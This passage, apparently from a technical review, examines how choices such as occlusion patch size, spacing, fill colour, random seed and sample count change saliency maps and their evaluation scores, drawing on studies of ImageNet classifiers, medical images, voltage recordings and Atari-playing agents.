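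The researchers used 1,735 ImageNet photographs, drawn at random from those that all four networks classified correctly. Two of the networks were ordinary versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The other two were robust versions of the same designs, trained to resist small input changes meant to fool them. That training reduces accuracy, so the robust networks classified 51% and 56% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 69% and 76% for the ordinary ones.

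For each photograph, Bansal and colleagues made a reference map, changed only one setting and compared the new map with the reference. The table lists the main comparisons.

| Method | Setting | Reference | Other values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Patch size, wide range | 29 | 5, 17, 41, 53 |
| Occlusion | Patch size, narrow range | 53 | 52, 54 |
| LIME | Random seed | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| LIME | Number of samples | 500 | 1,000 |
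| SmoothGrad | Number of samples | 50 | 100, 200, 500, 800 |
| SmoothGrad | Strength of the noise | 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | Blur radius | 10 | 5, 30 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | Number of steps | 300 | 10, 150, 450 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | Random seed | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Some of these changes are much larger than others. Going from 50 to 800 samples is a 16-fold increase, while going from 53 to 54 pixels is a 2% increase. The results therefore depend as much on the ranges the researchers picked as on the settings.

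### Tennis balls of two sizes

Before turning to photographs, Bansal and colleagues ran occlusion with patches of 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels on two artificial images. Each image shows a tennis ball on a black background 224 pixels wide. The ball is 19 pixels wide in one image and 84 in the other.

On the large ball, the three smallest patches gave blank maps. If the ball is a circle, a 29-pixel patch hides at most 15% of it and a 41-pixel patch about 30%, so the network's prediction apparently held until somewhere between 15% and 30% of the ball was hidden. Measuring the probability instead of the raw score may also have contributed to the blank maps. Bansal and colleagues give a probability of 0.998 for "tennis ball", and when a probability is that close to 1, the raw score can drop a good deal before the probability visibly changes.

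On the small ball, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was much larger than the ball, because a larger patch overlaps the ball from more positions. A 53-pixel patch touches a 19-pixel ball from 71 positions across the image and covers it completely from 35 of them. The map would therefore have a wide highlighted area even if the network used only the ball.

Matching the patch to the object requires knowing the object's size, which Bansal and colleagues point out is normally unknown. In their photograph of a large white fence, even the 53-pixel patch barely changed the probability, and the map was almost empty.

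### Changes on real photographs

The next table shows how similar the maps remained, measured by SSIM and averaged over all 1,735 photographs. The last column gives the localisation error on the ordinary ResNet-50, where lower is better. The number after the plus-minus sign is the standard deviation across settings for each photograph, averaged over all photographs.

| Setting changed | GoogLeNet | Robust GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 | Localisation error, ResNet-50 |
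|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion patch, wide range | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.416 ± 0.283 |
| Occlusion patch, narrow range | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.465 ± 0.118 |
| LIME seed | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.295 ± 0.157 |
| SmoothGrad samples | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.263 ± 0.114 |
| Meaningful Perturbation seed | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.265 ± 0.189 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that occlusion is more sensitive to patch size than SmoothGrad and Meaningful Perturbation are to their settings. This holds for the average over all four networks, where the SSIM is 0.70 for occlusion with the wide range of patch sizes and 0.84 for each of the other two methods. The gap comes entirely from the robust networks. On the two ordinary networks, the averages are 0.72 for occlusion, 0.71 for SmoothGrad and 0.73 for Meaningful Perturbation. LIME has the lowest average on the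 ordinary networks, 0.57, although only the seed changed.

The SSIM values for occlusion also need careful interpretation because the researchers did not rescale its maps before comparing them. Larger patches tend to give larger scores, so two maps with the same pattern can have a lower SSIM just because they differ in strength. Two nearly blank maps, however, have a high SSIM, which might partly explain why the ordinary ResNet-50 seems so stable.

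Within the narrow range, localisation error varied far more than the maps did. As mentioned earlier, the paper's text gives the standard deviation of this error as a tenth of the mean, but in the supplement it is about a quarter of the mean for both GoogLeNet (0.093 on a mean of 0.352) and ResNet-50 (0.118 on 0.465). The 10% in the text is probably the standard deviation itself, in percentage points of error.

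The score may change a lot when the map hardly does because localisation is commonly scored as pass or fail, and a box passes if it overlaps the true box by more than half. If Bansal and colleagues used this rule, a slight change in the map could move a borderline box across the threshold.

Some of the apparent effect of patch size may also come from how patch size combines with the fixed spacing. By the formula in the supplement, patches of 52 and 53 pixels both produce a grid 58 cells wide, but a patch of 54 pixels produces one 57 cells wide. When the program stretches the two sizes of grid to fit the photograph, the same hot spot can land in positions about 3 pixels apart.

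### Why averages over a dataset look stable

Suppose one patch size gives localisation errors of 0.2 and 0.8 on two photographs, and another gives 0.8 and 0.2. The average error is 0.5 for both patch sizes, even though each photograph's error changes by 0.6. A paper that reported only the average would make patch size look unimportant.

Bansal and colleagues calculated both kinds of variation. For single explanations, they took the standard deviation of each photograph's score across the settings and averaged it over the photographs, which is the figure in the table above. Over all the settings in that table, it was 51% of the mean localisation error for the ordinary networks and 31% for the robust ones. Insertion and deletion scores varied less. To measure how much a typical published result varies, they averaged each setting's scores over the whole dataset and then took the standard deviation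 of those averages.

In the second calculation, changing the number of segments in LIME moved the average insertion score 130.5 times as much as changing the random seed. In Meaningful Perturbation, changing the number of steps moved the score 74 times as much as changing the seed, and changing the blur radius moved it 16.6 times as much.

Despite these ratios, the seed may still matter for a single map. A new seed raises the score on some photographs and lowers it on others, so most of its effect cancels in the average. If the changes are independent across photographs, averaging over 1,735 photographs shrinks the seed's effect by a factor of about 42. Changing the number of segments seems to shift the score in the same direction on many photographs, and averaging does not remove that shift. The same numbers would be consistent with a ratio of 3 or a little more on a single photograph.

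Someone comparing LIME with other methods over thousands of photographs can mostly ignore the seed but has to fix and report the number of segments. For a doctor looking at a LIME map of one scan, the seed matters too. Increasing the number of samples from 500 to 1,000 also changed LIME's maps, so the default sample size doesn't guarantee a stable map.

### Robust networks and smoother maps

Gradient-based methods gave steadier maps on the robust networks than on the ordinary ones. For SmoothGrad, the SSIM between the reference map and the maps made with more samples was at least 0.96 on both robust networks. The difference was large for one photograph, whose SmoothGrad maps had an SSIM of 0.92 on the robust ResNet-50 and 0.36 on the ordinary one.

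The plain input gradients help explain this. On the robust networks, they already show recognisable outlines, such as a goblet's, and they hardly change when random noise is added to the photograph. The rank correlation between the gradients before and after adding noise was about 36 times as high on the robust networks as on the ordinary ones. If SmoothGrad's noisy copies all have nearly the same gradient, averaging more of them makes little difference.

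Meaningful Perturbation also uses gradients to improve its mask. In an example with a studio couch, the mask for the robust ResNet-50 settled after about 10 steps. The mask for the ordinary network kept changing through 450 steps and became noisy again at several points, so the map depends on when the user stops. A larger blur radius made the ordinary network's maps more scattered but the robust network's maps smoother and more concentrated.

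Robust training gave no such benefit for occlusion. Over the wide range of patch sizes, the robust ResNet-50 had a lower SSIM than the ordinary one, 0.69 against 0.82. LIME's maps were somewhat steadier on the robust networks when measured by SSIM, but not on all three similarity measures. Bansal and colleagues suggest this is because robust training protects a network against small changes to many pixels, while a grey square or a missing segment is a larger change.

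Raising SmoothGrad's sample count can smooth an ordinary network's maps, but Bansal and colleagues found that it also makes them more similar to a robust network's maps. They compared the ordinary ResNet-50's SmoothGrad maps with the robust network's plain gradients. As the count rose from zero to 800, the average similarity grew to as much as 1.4 times its starting value. Integrated Gradients showed the same trend when they compared its maps with the robust network's Gradient × Input maps. A reader might therefore conclude that the ordinary network is as dependable as the robust one, even though the two respond very differently to noise.

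It's less clear that the likeness is misleading. Both networks had classified all of these photographs correctly, so they may well have used some of the same evidence, and smoothing may have removed noise that was hiding it. Telling whether the likeness is real or produced by smoothing would take a separate measure of what each network uses, which the study doesn't have. Readers who take a smooth map as a sign of a robust network are most likely to be misled, since the smoothness may come from the sample count.

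### Patch size with a known target in medical images

The tennis ball images had one advantage over the photographs because they contained nothing else for the network to use. Thunold, Riegler and colleagues (2023), in *A Deep Diagnostic Framework Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Clustering*, did something similar with real medical images. They took 10,000 images of the digestive tract and added a yellow rectangle or a blue ellipse to a copy of each. Then they trained a ResNet-50 to tell the altered copies from the originals. Because the background was the same in both classes, only the shape could distinguish them, and the network classified every test image correctly.

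They made occlusion maps of one image with an ellipse, using four patch sizes.

| Patch | Size relative to the ellipse | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | About 150% | Much heat outside the ellipse |
| 48 | About the same | Less heat outside, but still over a large area |
| 32 | 75% | More precise |
| 24 | 50% | Even less heat outside, but parts of the ellipse missing |

Thunold and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which larger patches improve recall and smaller ones improve precision. The result agrees with the tennis ball results, except that here a patch half the size of the object still produced a map, while a patch about a third of the large ball's width produced none.

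Thunold and colleagues judged this by eye from a single image, and their display suppresses scores below 0.1 and amplifies those above it, so a score of 0.2 appears as about 0.65. With a large patch, many positions overlap only the edge of the ellipse, and the amplification would make their modest scores look important. The maps were also consistently shifted towards the upper left. The researchers suspected that the patch size, the way the patch moves or the network's design caused the shift, but did not find out which.

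Another way to deal with the trade-off is to average maps made with different patch sizes. *Modular machine learning for Alzheimer's disease classification from retinal vasculature* (2021) does this with patches of 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels on images of the blood vessels in the eye. This avoids dependence on one size, but researchers still have to choose the range of sizes and how to weight them. In this study, they rescale the scores at each size to between 0 and 1 before averaging. If the one-pixel patches barely affect the network, their map is mostly noise, yet after rescaling it counts as much as the others.

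### A one-cycle window on voltage recordings

The voltage recordings that Chen and colleagues studied in 2026 do suggest a natural patch size, the mains cycle. Each recording covers ten cycles, or 640 samples. They say their one-cycle window of 64 samples and spacing of 8 follow from the structure of the signal, without free tuning. They also note that one cycle is the shortest window that can remove a full period of a repeating disturbance such as flicker, and that the spacing gives a time step shorter than the shortest type of event they consider from the industry standard.

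They then tested windows of 16, 32, 64 and 128 samples on 1,500 recordings, 100 for each of 15 types of disturbance. The recordings are artificial, so the exact interval of each disturbance is known.

Instead of making a single ordinary occlusion map for each recording, Chen and colleagues drew 100 slightly different versions of the trained network and made an occlusion map with each. They summarised the 100 maps by their mean or by a percentile at each moment. A 5th-percentile map is high only where nearly all the versions give a high score. The table shows relevance mass accuracy and overlap, both measured against the true interval.

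| Window | Cycles | Mass accuracy, 5th percentile | Mass accuracy, mean map | Overlap, 25th percentile | Overlap, mean map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | ¼ | 0.680 | 0.651 | 0.632 | 0.624 |
| 32 | ½ | 0.678 | 0.661 | 0.668 | 0.654 |
| 64 | 1 | 0.691 | 0.667 | 0.716 | 0.703 |
| 128 | 2 | 0.685 | 0.671 | 0.712 | 0.705 |

Overlap is clearly worse with windows shorter than a cycle, as Chen and colleagues had predicted. The table doesn't show whether one cycle or two (64 or 128) is better, because the differences between them are smaller than the variation between test sets. The mean maps score slightly better with the longer window on both measures. Mass accuracy changes little anywhere in the table. The number of network versions mattered less than the window length, and the 5th-percentile mass accuracy varied by less than 0.005 between 10 and 200 versions.

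The averages probably understate how much the window matters for some disturbances. In eight of the 15 types, including harmonics and flicker, the disturbance covers almost the whole recording. To compute overlap, Chen and colleagues select the highest-scoring samples, taking as many as there are in the disturbance, so any map scores close to 1 on these eight types. If their scores stay near 1 whatever the window, the other seven types must account for the whole rise of 0.084 in average overlap between windows of 16 and 64. Overlap for those seven would then rise by about 0.18 on average.

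The best window size may differ among those seven types. Three of them (impulsive transients, notches and spikes) are very short events, and Chen and colleagues attribute their poor scores in the main experiment partly to the resolution of the occlusion window. A window of 16 might work better for a spike but worse for a sag. The sensitivity analysis reports only the averages over all 15 types, so it can't show whether the best size varies by type.

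The scores also measure only localisation, so a window could produce a saliency map that matches the true interval better without being more faithful to the network. Chen and colleagues compute insertion and deletion scores elsewhere in the study, but not for the different windows.

### Direct tests of spacing

Chen and colleagues say they will measure sensitivity to both the window and the spacing, but every configuration in their results has a spacing of 8.

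Bansal and colleagues didn't test the effect of spacing either; they kept it at 3 throughout. By the formula given earlier, their five patch sizes already require about 22,000 runs per photograph, or about 152 million for all the photographs and networks. A spacing of 1 would have multiplied this by about nine, but larger spacings would have added relatively few runs.

Medical imaging papers use different spacings but don't compare them. Thunold and colleagues used a spacing of 8 with a patch size of 24 on one dataset and a spacing of 16 with a patch size of 64 on another, so patch size, spacing and data all changed together. *Siamese neural networks for continuous disease severity evaluation and change detection* (2020) chose the patch size by trial, 8 pixels for retinal photographs and 32 for knee X-rays, but kept the spacing at 8 for both. The patches therefore sit side by side without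 overlapping on the retinal photographs, while most pixels in the knee X-rays are covered by 16 different patches.

Two papers from 2026 also do not compare spacings. *Explainable ensemble transfer learning for skin lesion classification with multi-method explainability validation* uses a patch of 28 and a spacing of 14, which it describes as a balance between computation and resolution, but it reports no other values for comparison. *Explainable Breast Cancer Detection Using Hierarchical Multi-Scale and Edge-Aware Transformer Networks* uses a spacing of 22 and states that mask size and spacing will be evaluated empirically, but its results do not include this evaluation.

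That leaves very little direct evidence. *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis* described a "sawtooth" pattern with overly wide spacing in 2019, but in a related method. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, whose search is covered in the next section, ranks whole combinations of settings. None of the studies discussed here holds the patch size fixed, changes only the spacing, and measures how much the maps or their scores change.

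Vision transformers make the gap more important because they divide the image into their own grid of patches. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) tested how well these networks classify images with randomly chosen squares removed. They were much more accurate when each missing square covered only whole patches, as with a 7 by 7 grid, which fits their usual 14 by 14 grid. They were also fairly accurate with an 8 by 8 grid, which doesn't line up with theirs, so alignment only partly explains their robustness. With very large squares, from a 4 by 4 grid, they lost much of their advantage over convolutional networks.

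That experiment measured accuracy and made no saliency maps, but it suggests one way spacing could affect them. In a 224-pixel image, each of the transformer's patches is 16 pixels wide. A 32-pixel occlusion patch that lines up with the grid hides exactly four of them. If it moves 8 pixels across and 8 down, it touches nine but fully hides only one. With a spacing of 8, the program would alternate between aligned and misaligned positions, and the map could show a regular pattern unrelated to the photograph. A spacing of 16 would keep every occlusion patch aligned but give a coarser map. Comparing the two spacings on the same transformer would be a simple test.

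## A search over thousands of settings for Atari-playing agents

Huber, Limmer and André tried 4,918 combinations of settings for saliency maps of agents that play Atari games. They released *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* in 2021 and published a fuller journal version in 2022. Each agent is a neural network that receives the last few frames of a game and chooses an action, such as moving left or firing. The network is trained by reinforcement learning, in which it plays the game and adjusts its weights towards choices that lead to more points later, without anyone labelling the right action for each frame.

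A saliency map can explain an agent's choice of action or its estimate of future points. Covering the score display might change that estimate without affecting the choice of action. The user therefore has to choose which output to explain, in addition to the usual settings.

### Blurring a small disc

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of the five methods in the search. The method blurs a small area of the frame instead of covering it with a coloured patch, because a patch such as a grey square adds colour and edges that were not in the frame. If the blurred area contains the ball in Pong, the agent no longer has precise information about the ball's position.

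Let $I$ be the current frame and $A$ a blurred copy of the whole frame. The program mixes the two:

$$I'_{ij} = I \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + A \odot M_{ij}$$

$M_{ij}$ is a mask of numbers between 0 and 1 that is highest at pixel $(i,j)$ and falls off with distance, and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The result is the original frame with a soft-edged blurred disc around $(i,j)$. The saliency of that position is

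$$S_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(I) - \pi(I'_{ij}) \rVert^2$$

Here $\pi(I)$ is the list of the agent's raw scores, one for each action, and the squared double bars mean the sum of squared differences. Applying the same formula to the agent's estimate of future points gives a second map.

Squaring removes the sign, so the map can't show whether a region raises or lowers an action's score. The formula also counts every action, including those the agent rejected. If a blur raised the raw scores of all four actions by 1, the saliency would be 2, even though the agent's probabilities, which depend only on the differences between the scores, would stay the same.

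For the method's three parameters, Greydanus and colleagues chose a standard deviation of 3 pixels for blurring the copy, a standard deviation of 5 pixels for the mask, and a spacing of 5 pixels between disc positions in each direction. On their frames of 80 by 80 pixels, this takes 256 positions instead of 6,400, and the program interpolates between them. They chose this spacing because it "produced good saliency maps at lower computational cost". In the 2017 workshop version, they had called the maps "acceptable". They don't explain their choice of width for the blur or the mask, or report results for other values.

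A spacing of 5 leaves no gaps. If the mask is 1 at its centre, it is still 0.78 midway between four neighbouring centres, where pixels are farthest from any centre. Every pixel away from the border is therefore mostly blurred in at least one run, though interpolation can still misplace a peak by a few pixels.

Greydanus and colleagues checked the method by adding "hint pixels" to the frames that revealed the move an expert agent would most likely make. In all three games they tried, the maps clearly separated agents trained with useful hints from control agents trained with random ones. This shows the method can find a known cue, but not that a spacing of 5 works better than 3 or 8. A later reproduction, xaitk-saliency's *Saliency Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, keeps the original spacing of 5 and blur of 3 pixels.

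### Four games and four ways of scoring

Huber and colleagues trained one agent each for Pac-Man (the MsPacman version), Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite. The agents are deep Q-networks, which receive four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels and output a q-value for every action, which estimates the future reward if the agent takes that action now. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders very well but played Pac-Man and Frostbite poorly.

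The researchers tested the blur method, which they call Noise Sensitivity, along with occlusion, RISE, LIME and SARFA. SARFA, which was designed for agents, gives a region a high score if disturbing it lowers the probability of the chosen action but leaves the relative probabilities of the other actions mostly unchanged.

The researchers judged the maps by insertion scores, restoring 84 pixels at a time. They left out the deletion test because they considered it too similar to how these methods make their maps. They ran the insertion test once starting from a black frame and once from random noise to reduce the influence of the fill.

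They also measured two outputs. The first was the q-value of the chosen action, divided by its value on the complete frame. The second was the advantage, which subtracts the average q-value over all actions:

$$\text{Adv}(I,a) = q(I,a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'} q(I,a')$$

Here $a$ is the chosen action and $n$ is the number of actions. Suppose three actions have q-values of 50, 48 and 46, so the first has an advantage of 2. If a patch lowers all three by 10, the first action's q-value drops by a fifth, but its advantage is still 2. The patch covers something that affects the agent's prospects but not its choice of action. Pac-Man's score display seems to be an example. None of the SARFA maps the researchers examined highlighted it, although the other methods frequently did.

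The researchers tested each setting four ways, with black and random fills for each of two outputs. To rank the settings, they averaged the two results for each output, standardised the two averages and added them. A combined score of 0 is therefore average, and a negative score is below average.

These scores can't be compared between methods. The paper lists scores for all ten blur radii, and they add up to exactly zero, so the researchers must have standardised them within that method. The scores of 6.76 for occlusion and 3.08 for blurring measure how far each setting stands above other settings of the same method.

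### Choosing ten states

Trying all 4,918 combinations on 1,000 states of a game would take about 170 days at three seconds per map. Huber and colleagues tuned on ten states instead. They tested 22 candidate sets of ten to find one that represented the whole stream well. They drew ten of the sets at random and made the other 12 with variants of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an algorithm that picks states important to the agent's strategy and not too similar to each other.

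They ranked 28 occlusion settings on all 1,000 Pac-Man states, then ranked the same settings on each small set and compared the result with the full ranking. The best set came from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with a strict limit on similarity. Its rank correlation with the full ranking was 0.96 for the advantage and 0.95 for the q-value. With a loose limit, the algorithm did worse than random selection.

Those correlations are high, but they are the best of 22 attempts, so they are somewhat inflated. The check covered only occlusion and only Pac-Man. It also probably missed the settings that mattered most. Nine of the ten best occlusion settings in the search had patches of 1 to 3 pixels, but the check seems to have used the same 28 variants that the paper describes in another test, which have patch sizes from 4 to 10.

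### How computing time decided the settings

Most of the 4,918 combinations belong to RISE and LIME, which have many settings, so the total gives little information about patch size. Occlusion accounts for 40 (ten patch sizes, two colours, and raw q-values or probabilities), SARFA for 20 and the blur method for 10.

The table gives the combined scores for the four smallest sizes. The occlusion results are for black patches and raw q-values. The number of positions is based on the assumption that the spacing equals the patch size or radius.

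| Patch size or radius | Positions | Occlusion, score | Occlusion, seconds | Blur, score | Blur, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,056 | 6.76 | 10.94 | 2.21 | 22.84 |
| 2 | 1,764 | 2.33 | 2.80 | 3.08 | 5.79 |
| 3 | 784 | 0.32 | 1.26 | 0.94 | 2.62 |
| 4 | 441 | −0.06 | 0.69 | −0.05 | 1.48 |

One-pixel patches were clearly best for occlusion, but Huber and colleagues used 2-pixel patches in their main experiment because they allowed only settings that took at most three seconds per map. They set this limit to keep computing times comparable and to finish the experiment in a reasonable time. With one-pixel patches, the occlusion maps for 1,000 states of each game would have taken about 12 hours, and the researchers also needed maps for a separate test with partly randomised networks. For the blur method, the limit ruled out radius 1 and radius 2, so they used radius 3.

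The limit did not affect all methods equally.

| Method | Best score | Seconds | Score of the setting used | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 6.76 | 10.94 | 2.33 | 2.80 |
| Blur method | 3.08 | 5.79 | 0.94 | 2.62 |
| SARFA | 7.03 | 12.05 | 1.46 | 3.00 |
| RISE | 3.21 | 5.09 | 2.66 | 1.54 |
| LIME, Felzenszwalb segments | 4.35 | 10.73 | 2.55 | 1.71 |
| LIME, SLIC segments | 3.99 | 3.13 | 3.86 | 2.08 |
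| LIME, Quickshift segments | 6.24 | 11.38 | 4.23 | 2.75 |

In the main experiment, RISE and LIME with SLIC segments performed close to their best, while occlusion and SARFA performed far below theirs. The experiment therefore compares the methods under a time budget rather than at their best, which is sensible for someone with the same budget and hardware.

Which settings meet the time limit depends heavily on the hardware. All the times come from one model of graphics card, and the SARFA setting took exactly 3.00 seconds. On a slightly slower card it would have exceeded the limit, and the next best choice would have been a blurred disc of radius 8 instead of a black one of radius 2. A card four times as fast would have allowed one-pixel patches for occlusion.

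### Patch size and spacing changed together

The blur method in this search moves the disc by one radius at a time, so a larger disc also means a coarser grid. The radius and the density of positions can be set separately, as Greydanus (2017) does in his notebook for the original code, though he uses 5 for both.

Huber and colleagues don't state the spacing for occlusion, but their computing times indicate that it equaled the patch size. Compared with a patch size of 1, sizes of 2, 3 and 4 cut the time by factors of 3.9, 8.7 and 15.9. Side-by-side patches with no overlap would cut the number of runs by factors of 4, 9 and 16. With a fixed spacing of 1, a patch size of 4 would have saved only about 7% of the runs. The researchers followed a TensorFlow implementation, and stepping by the patch size was an established practice in TensorFlow code, as in RaphaelMeudec's *Perform occlusion sensitivity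 with Tensorflow 2.0* (2019).

The drop from 6.76 to 2.33 therefore has two possible causes. A 2-pixel patch hides more at once, and it also gives four pixels the same value, so the insertion test restores them in an arbitrary order. Running 2-pixel patches at a spacing of 1 would separate the causes, but it would take 6,889 runs per map, almost as many as one-pixel patches need.

In the blur results, radius 2 beat radius 1 although its grid was coarser, so a finer grid can't be the only thing that helps. Perhaps a disc of radius 1 disturbs the frame too little.

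Beyond radius 3, the blur scores follow no clear order. Radius 9 scored 0.68 and radius 10 scored 0.48, but radius 7 was the worst at −3.94. With so few positions on the frame and only ten states, the scores may depend heavily on whether a disc lands on an object. Radius 5, the value in Greydanus's notebook, ranked eighth out of ten with −0.84. This doesn't show that the original maps were poor, since the original agents had a different design and the insertion test measures only the chosen action.

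### Black and grey patches swap places

Black patches did well in the main experiment when the insertion test started from a black frame, and badly when it started from random noise. Huber and colleagues repeated the experiment with grey patches and changed nothing else. The table shows the insertion scores for the q-value, averaged over 1,000 states of each game. The last column of each group gives the score of a map of random numbers.

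| Game | Black test: black patches | Black test: grey patches | Black test: random map | Noise test: black patches | Noise test: grey patches | Noise test: random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 3.08 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 2.98 | 0.85 |
| Breakout | 3.16 | 1.99 | 2.13 | −0.72 | −0.83 | −2.21 |
| Frostbite | 5.65 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 3.54 | 0.88 |
| Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.48 | 0.56 | −0.70 | 0.07 | −1.10 |

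In Pac-Man, each colour does best on one test by a wide margin and worse than a random map on the other. The same is true in Frostbite. Grey patches do worse than a random map on the black test in all four games, although the difference in Frostbite is negligible. Breakout is the only game where the two colours are nearly equal on the noise test.

Part of the explanation is probably that the patch and the test remove information in the same way. Most Atari backgrounds are close to black, so a black patch deletes an object, and a black starting frame has no objects. The noise test uses values spread evenly between 0 and 1, which average to medium grey. This may be why grey patches work well with that test.

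For the q-value in Pac-Man, black and grey each fail one of the two tests, but averaging the tests hides this. The averages are 1.81 for black and 1.65 for grey, so the colours look almost interchangeable.

Blurring doesn't solve the problem either. Replacing SARFA's black discs with blurred ones raised its advantage score in Pac-Man from −0.74 to 1.12 on the noise test but lowered it from 1.70 to 0.23 on the black test. The researchers found this surprising because blurring is meant to avoid dependence on a colour. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency mAP Comparison* reports that, for convolutional networks more generally, supposedly neutral fills affect both the maps and their evaluation.

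The size of the scores is also hard to interpret. The q-value is divided by its value on the complete frame, so every curve ends at 1. An average of 5.65 in Frostbite means that the agent often valued a partly restored frame at several times the complete one. This can be reasonable, because a map with signs restores dangerous objects last, and until they appear the agent's prospects look better than they are. But the agent's estimates for half-black frames may also be wrong. States with a small original q-value also produce very large ratios, and the standard deviation between states in Pac-Man was 3.2, about as large as the average.

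The blur method is at a disadvantage in this test because its squared formula gives dangerous and helpful objects the same sign. It scored 0.58 in Frostbite on the black test. The researchers did not run the insertion test with only the sign or only the blurring changed, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the gap to occlusion.

Another experiment did separate the formula from the fill. It replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. The blur method's maps changed little when the output layer became random, which is a bad sign because that layer has the most direct influence on the decision. Using black discs instead of blur made hardly any difference. Measuring only the chosen action, as occlusion does, made the maps depend much more on the trained weights.

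### Tuning and ranking by the same score

The researchers used insertion scores both to pick the settings and to compare the methods, so a setting can score well at both stages because it resembles the test. One-pixel black patches closely resemble the black test, which also handles pixels separately and uses black to represent missing information. Their high combined score is therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness than it appears. Using four versions of the test reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because all four involve restoring pixels in order and measuring the output.

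No method scored highest in every game and test. On the black test, occlusion scored highest for the q-value in Pac-Man and Frostbite, and SARFA scored highest for the advantage in every game except Breakout. LIME did best on most tests in Breakout, perhaps because the tuning states came from Pac-Man. RISE came closest to doing well overall, but it scored well below occlusion and SARFA when their fill suited the test. On the noise test for the advantage, a random map beat every method in Frostbite and Space Invaders until the researchers changed the fills.

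Huber and colleagues conclude that none of the methods can be used to answer the general question of which region mattered most to the agent's decision, and that each suits a narrower question. Black SARFA in Pac-Man, for instance, shows which objects' presence mattered to the choice of action. Huber and colleagues recommend choosing a question first and then searching for settings that fit it, because adjusting a map by hand until it looks reasonable can produce a convincing picture of something the agent doesn't use.

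They also acknowledge that other versions of the insertion test might give different results, and they call for measures that depend less on such details. Their agents had only visual input, and they expect the difference between explaining an action and explaining a state's value to carry over to other kinds of input, but not the findings about fills. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats their advice to first work out which perturbation suits the task. Quantitative work of this kind still seems rare, since *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes saliency maps for agents as mainly an exploratory tool.

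## How published studies choose and report their settings

Huber and colleagues searched thousands of combinations because the purpose of their study was to compare saliency maps. Researchers who use the maps for something else, such as finding out whether doctors trust a classifier, may fix the settings and explain the choice in one sentence or not at all. Eight papers from 2019 to 2026 illustrate the reasons researchers give, but they aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how common each reason is.

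### Convention and library defaults

In *To Trust or Not to Trust*, Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and colleagues (2024) showed two radiologists chest X-rays, each with a ResNet18's prediction of COVID-19 pneumonia and a Grad-CAM map. They described the target layer as Grad-CAM's only hyperparameter and used the last convolutional layer because other researchers usually do. Their X-rays were 512 pixels wide, so that layer gave a map of 16 by 16 cells.

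The team concludes that the radiologists did not trust the Grad-CAM results. One radiologist accepted 21 of 80 cases and the other 14 of 78. A different layer might have changed this, but there seems to be a larger problem, because the radiologists accepted nearly all the wrong predictions (14 of 16 and 13 of 14) and rejected nearly all the correct ones (57 of 64 and 63 of 64). A coarse map probably wouldn't cause that pattern, so there may be an error in the table or a misunderstanding of the task. The display threshold also mattered, since trust fell when the display included more of the map's weaker areas.

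Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, follow the same convention but explain why. Their network detects depression from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They applied Grad-CAM to the network's final block because it holds the most abstract features and still has a time axis, which the next step removes by averaging.

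Conventions for occlusion patch size are less settled, and library defaults differ widely. Xplique's default patch is 3 pixels wide and XAITK-Saliency's is 50. On a 224×224 image, the 3-pixel patch covers about 0.02% of the area and the 50-pixel patch about 5%. Readers therefore can't tell the patch size from "default settings" unless the paper also names the library and its version.

A study that departs from convention needs to describe its settings more exactly. Frees, Bolling and Bhagirath (2025), in *Towards Optimal Convolutional Transfer Learning Architectures for Breast Lesion Classification*, trained classifiers on breast ultrasound images and knee scans. For ResNet50, they averaged the Grad-CAM maps from the "second to last and third to last" layer groups. They cite Selvaraju and colleagues' view that late convolutional layers best capture high-level spatial information, which supports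 using late layers but doesn't explain why they averaged two of them. Selvaraju and colleagues argued for using the last convolutional layer, and their ResNet maps got worse in earlier stages.

It's also unclear which layers these are. If the pooling step after the last stage counts as a group, the two targets are stages 4 and 3, with maps 8 and 16 cells wide for a 256-pixel image. If only the stages count, the targets are stages 3 and 2, with maps 16 and 32 cells wide. The layer names from the code would have settled this. The paper also states in one place that the maps show influence on the score of the true label, and in another that the target was always the predicted label, which is a different label when a scan is misclassified.

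### Settings chosen for how the map looks

Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, studied agents that move a simulated robot arm to a target, using camera images 64 pixels wide. They trained some of the agents with domain randomisation, which varies the simulation's colours and textures to help the agent cope better with the real world. After comparing Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, they used only occlusion in the rest of their analysis. They found its maps the most "interpretable" (their quotation marks) and wrote that it "subjectively works best overall".

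The agents' network has only two convolutional layers, so even the last one is shallow compared with those in a typical image classifier. This could partly explain why Grad-CAM's maps were hard to read. If so, the preference for occlusion might not hold for deeper networks.

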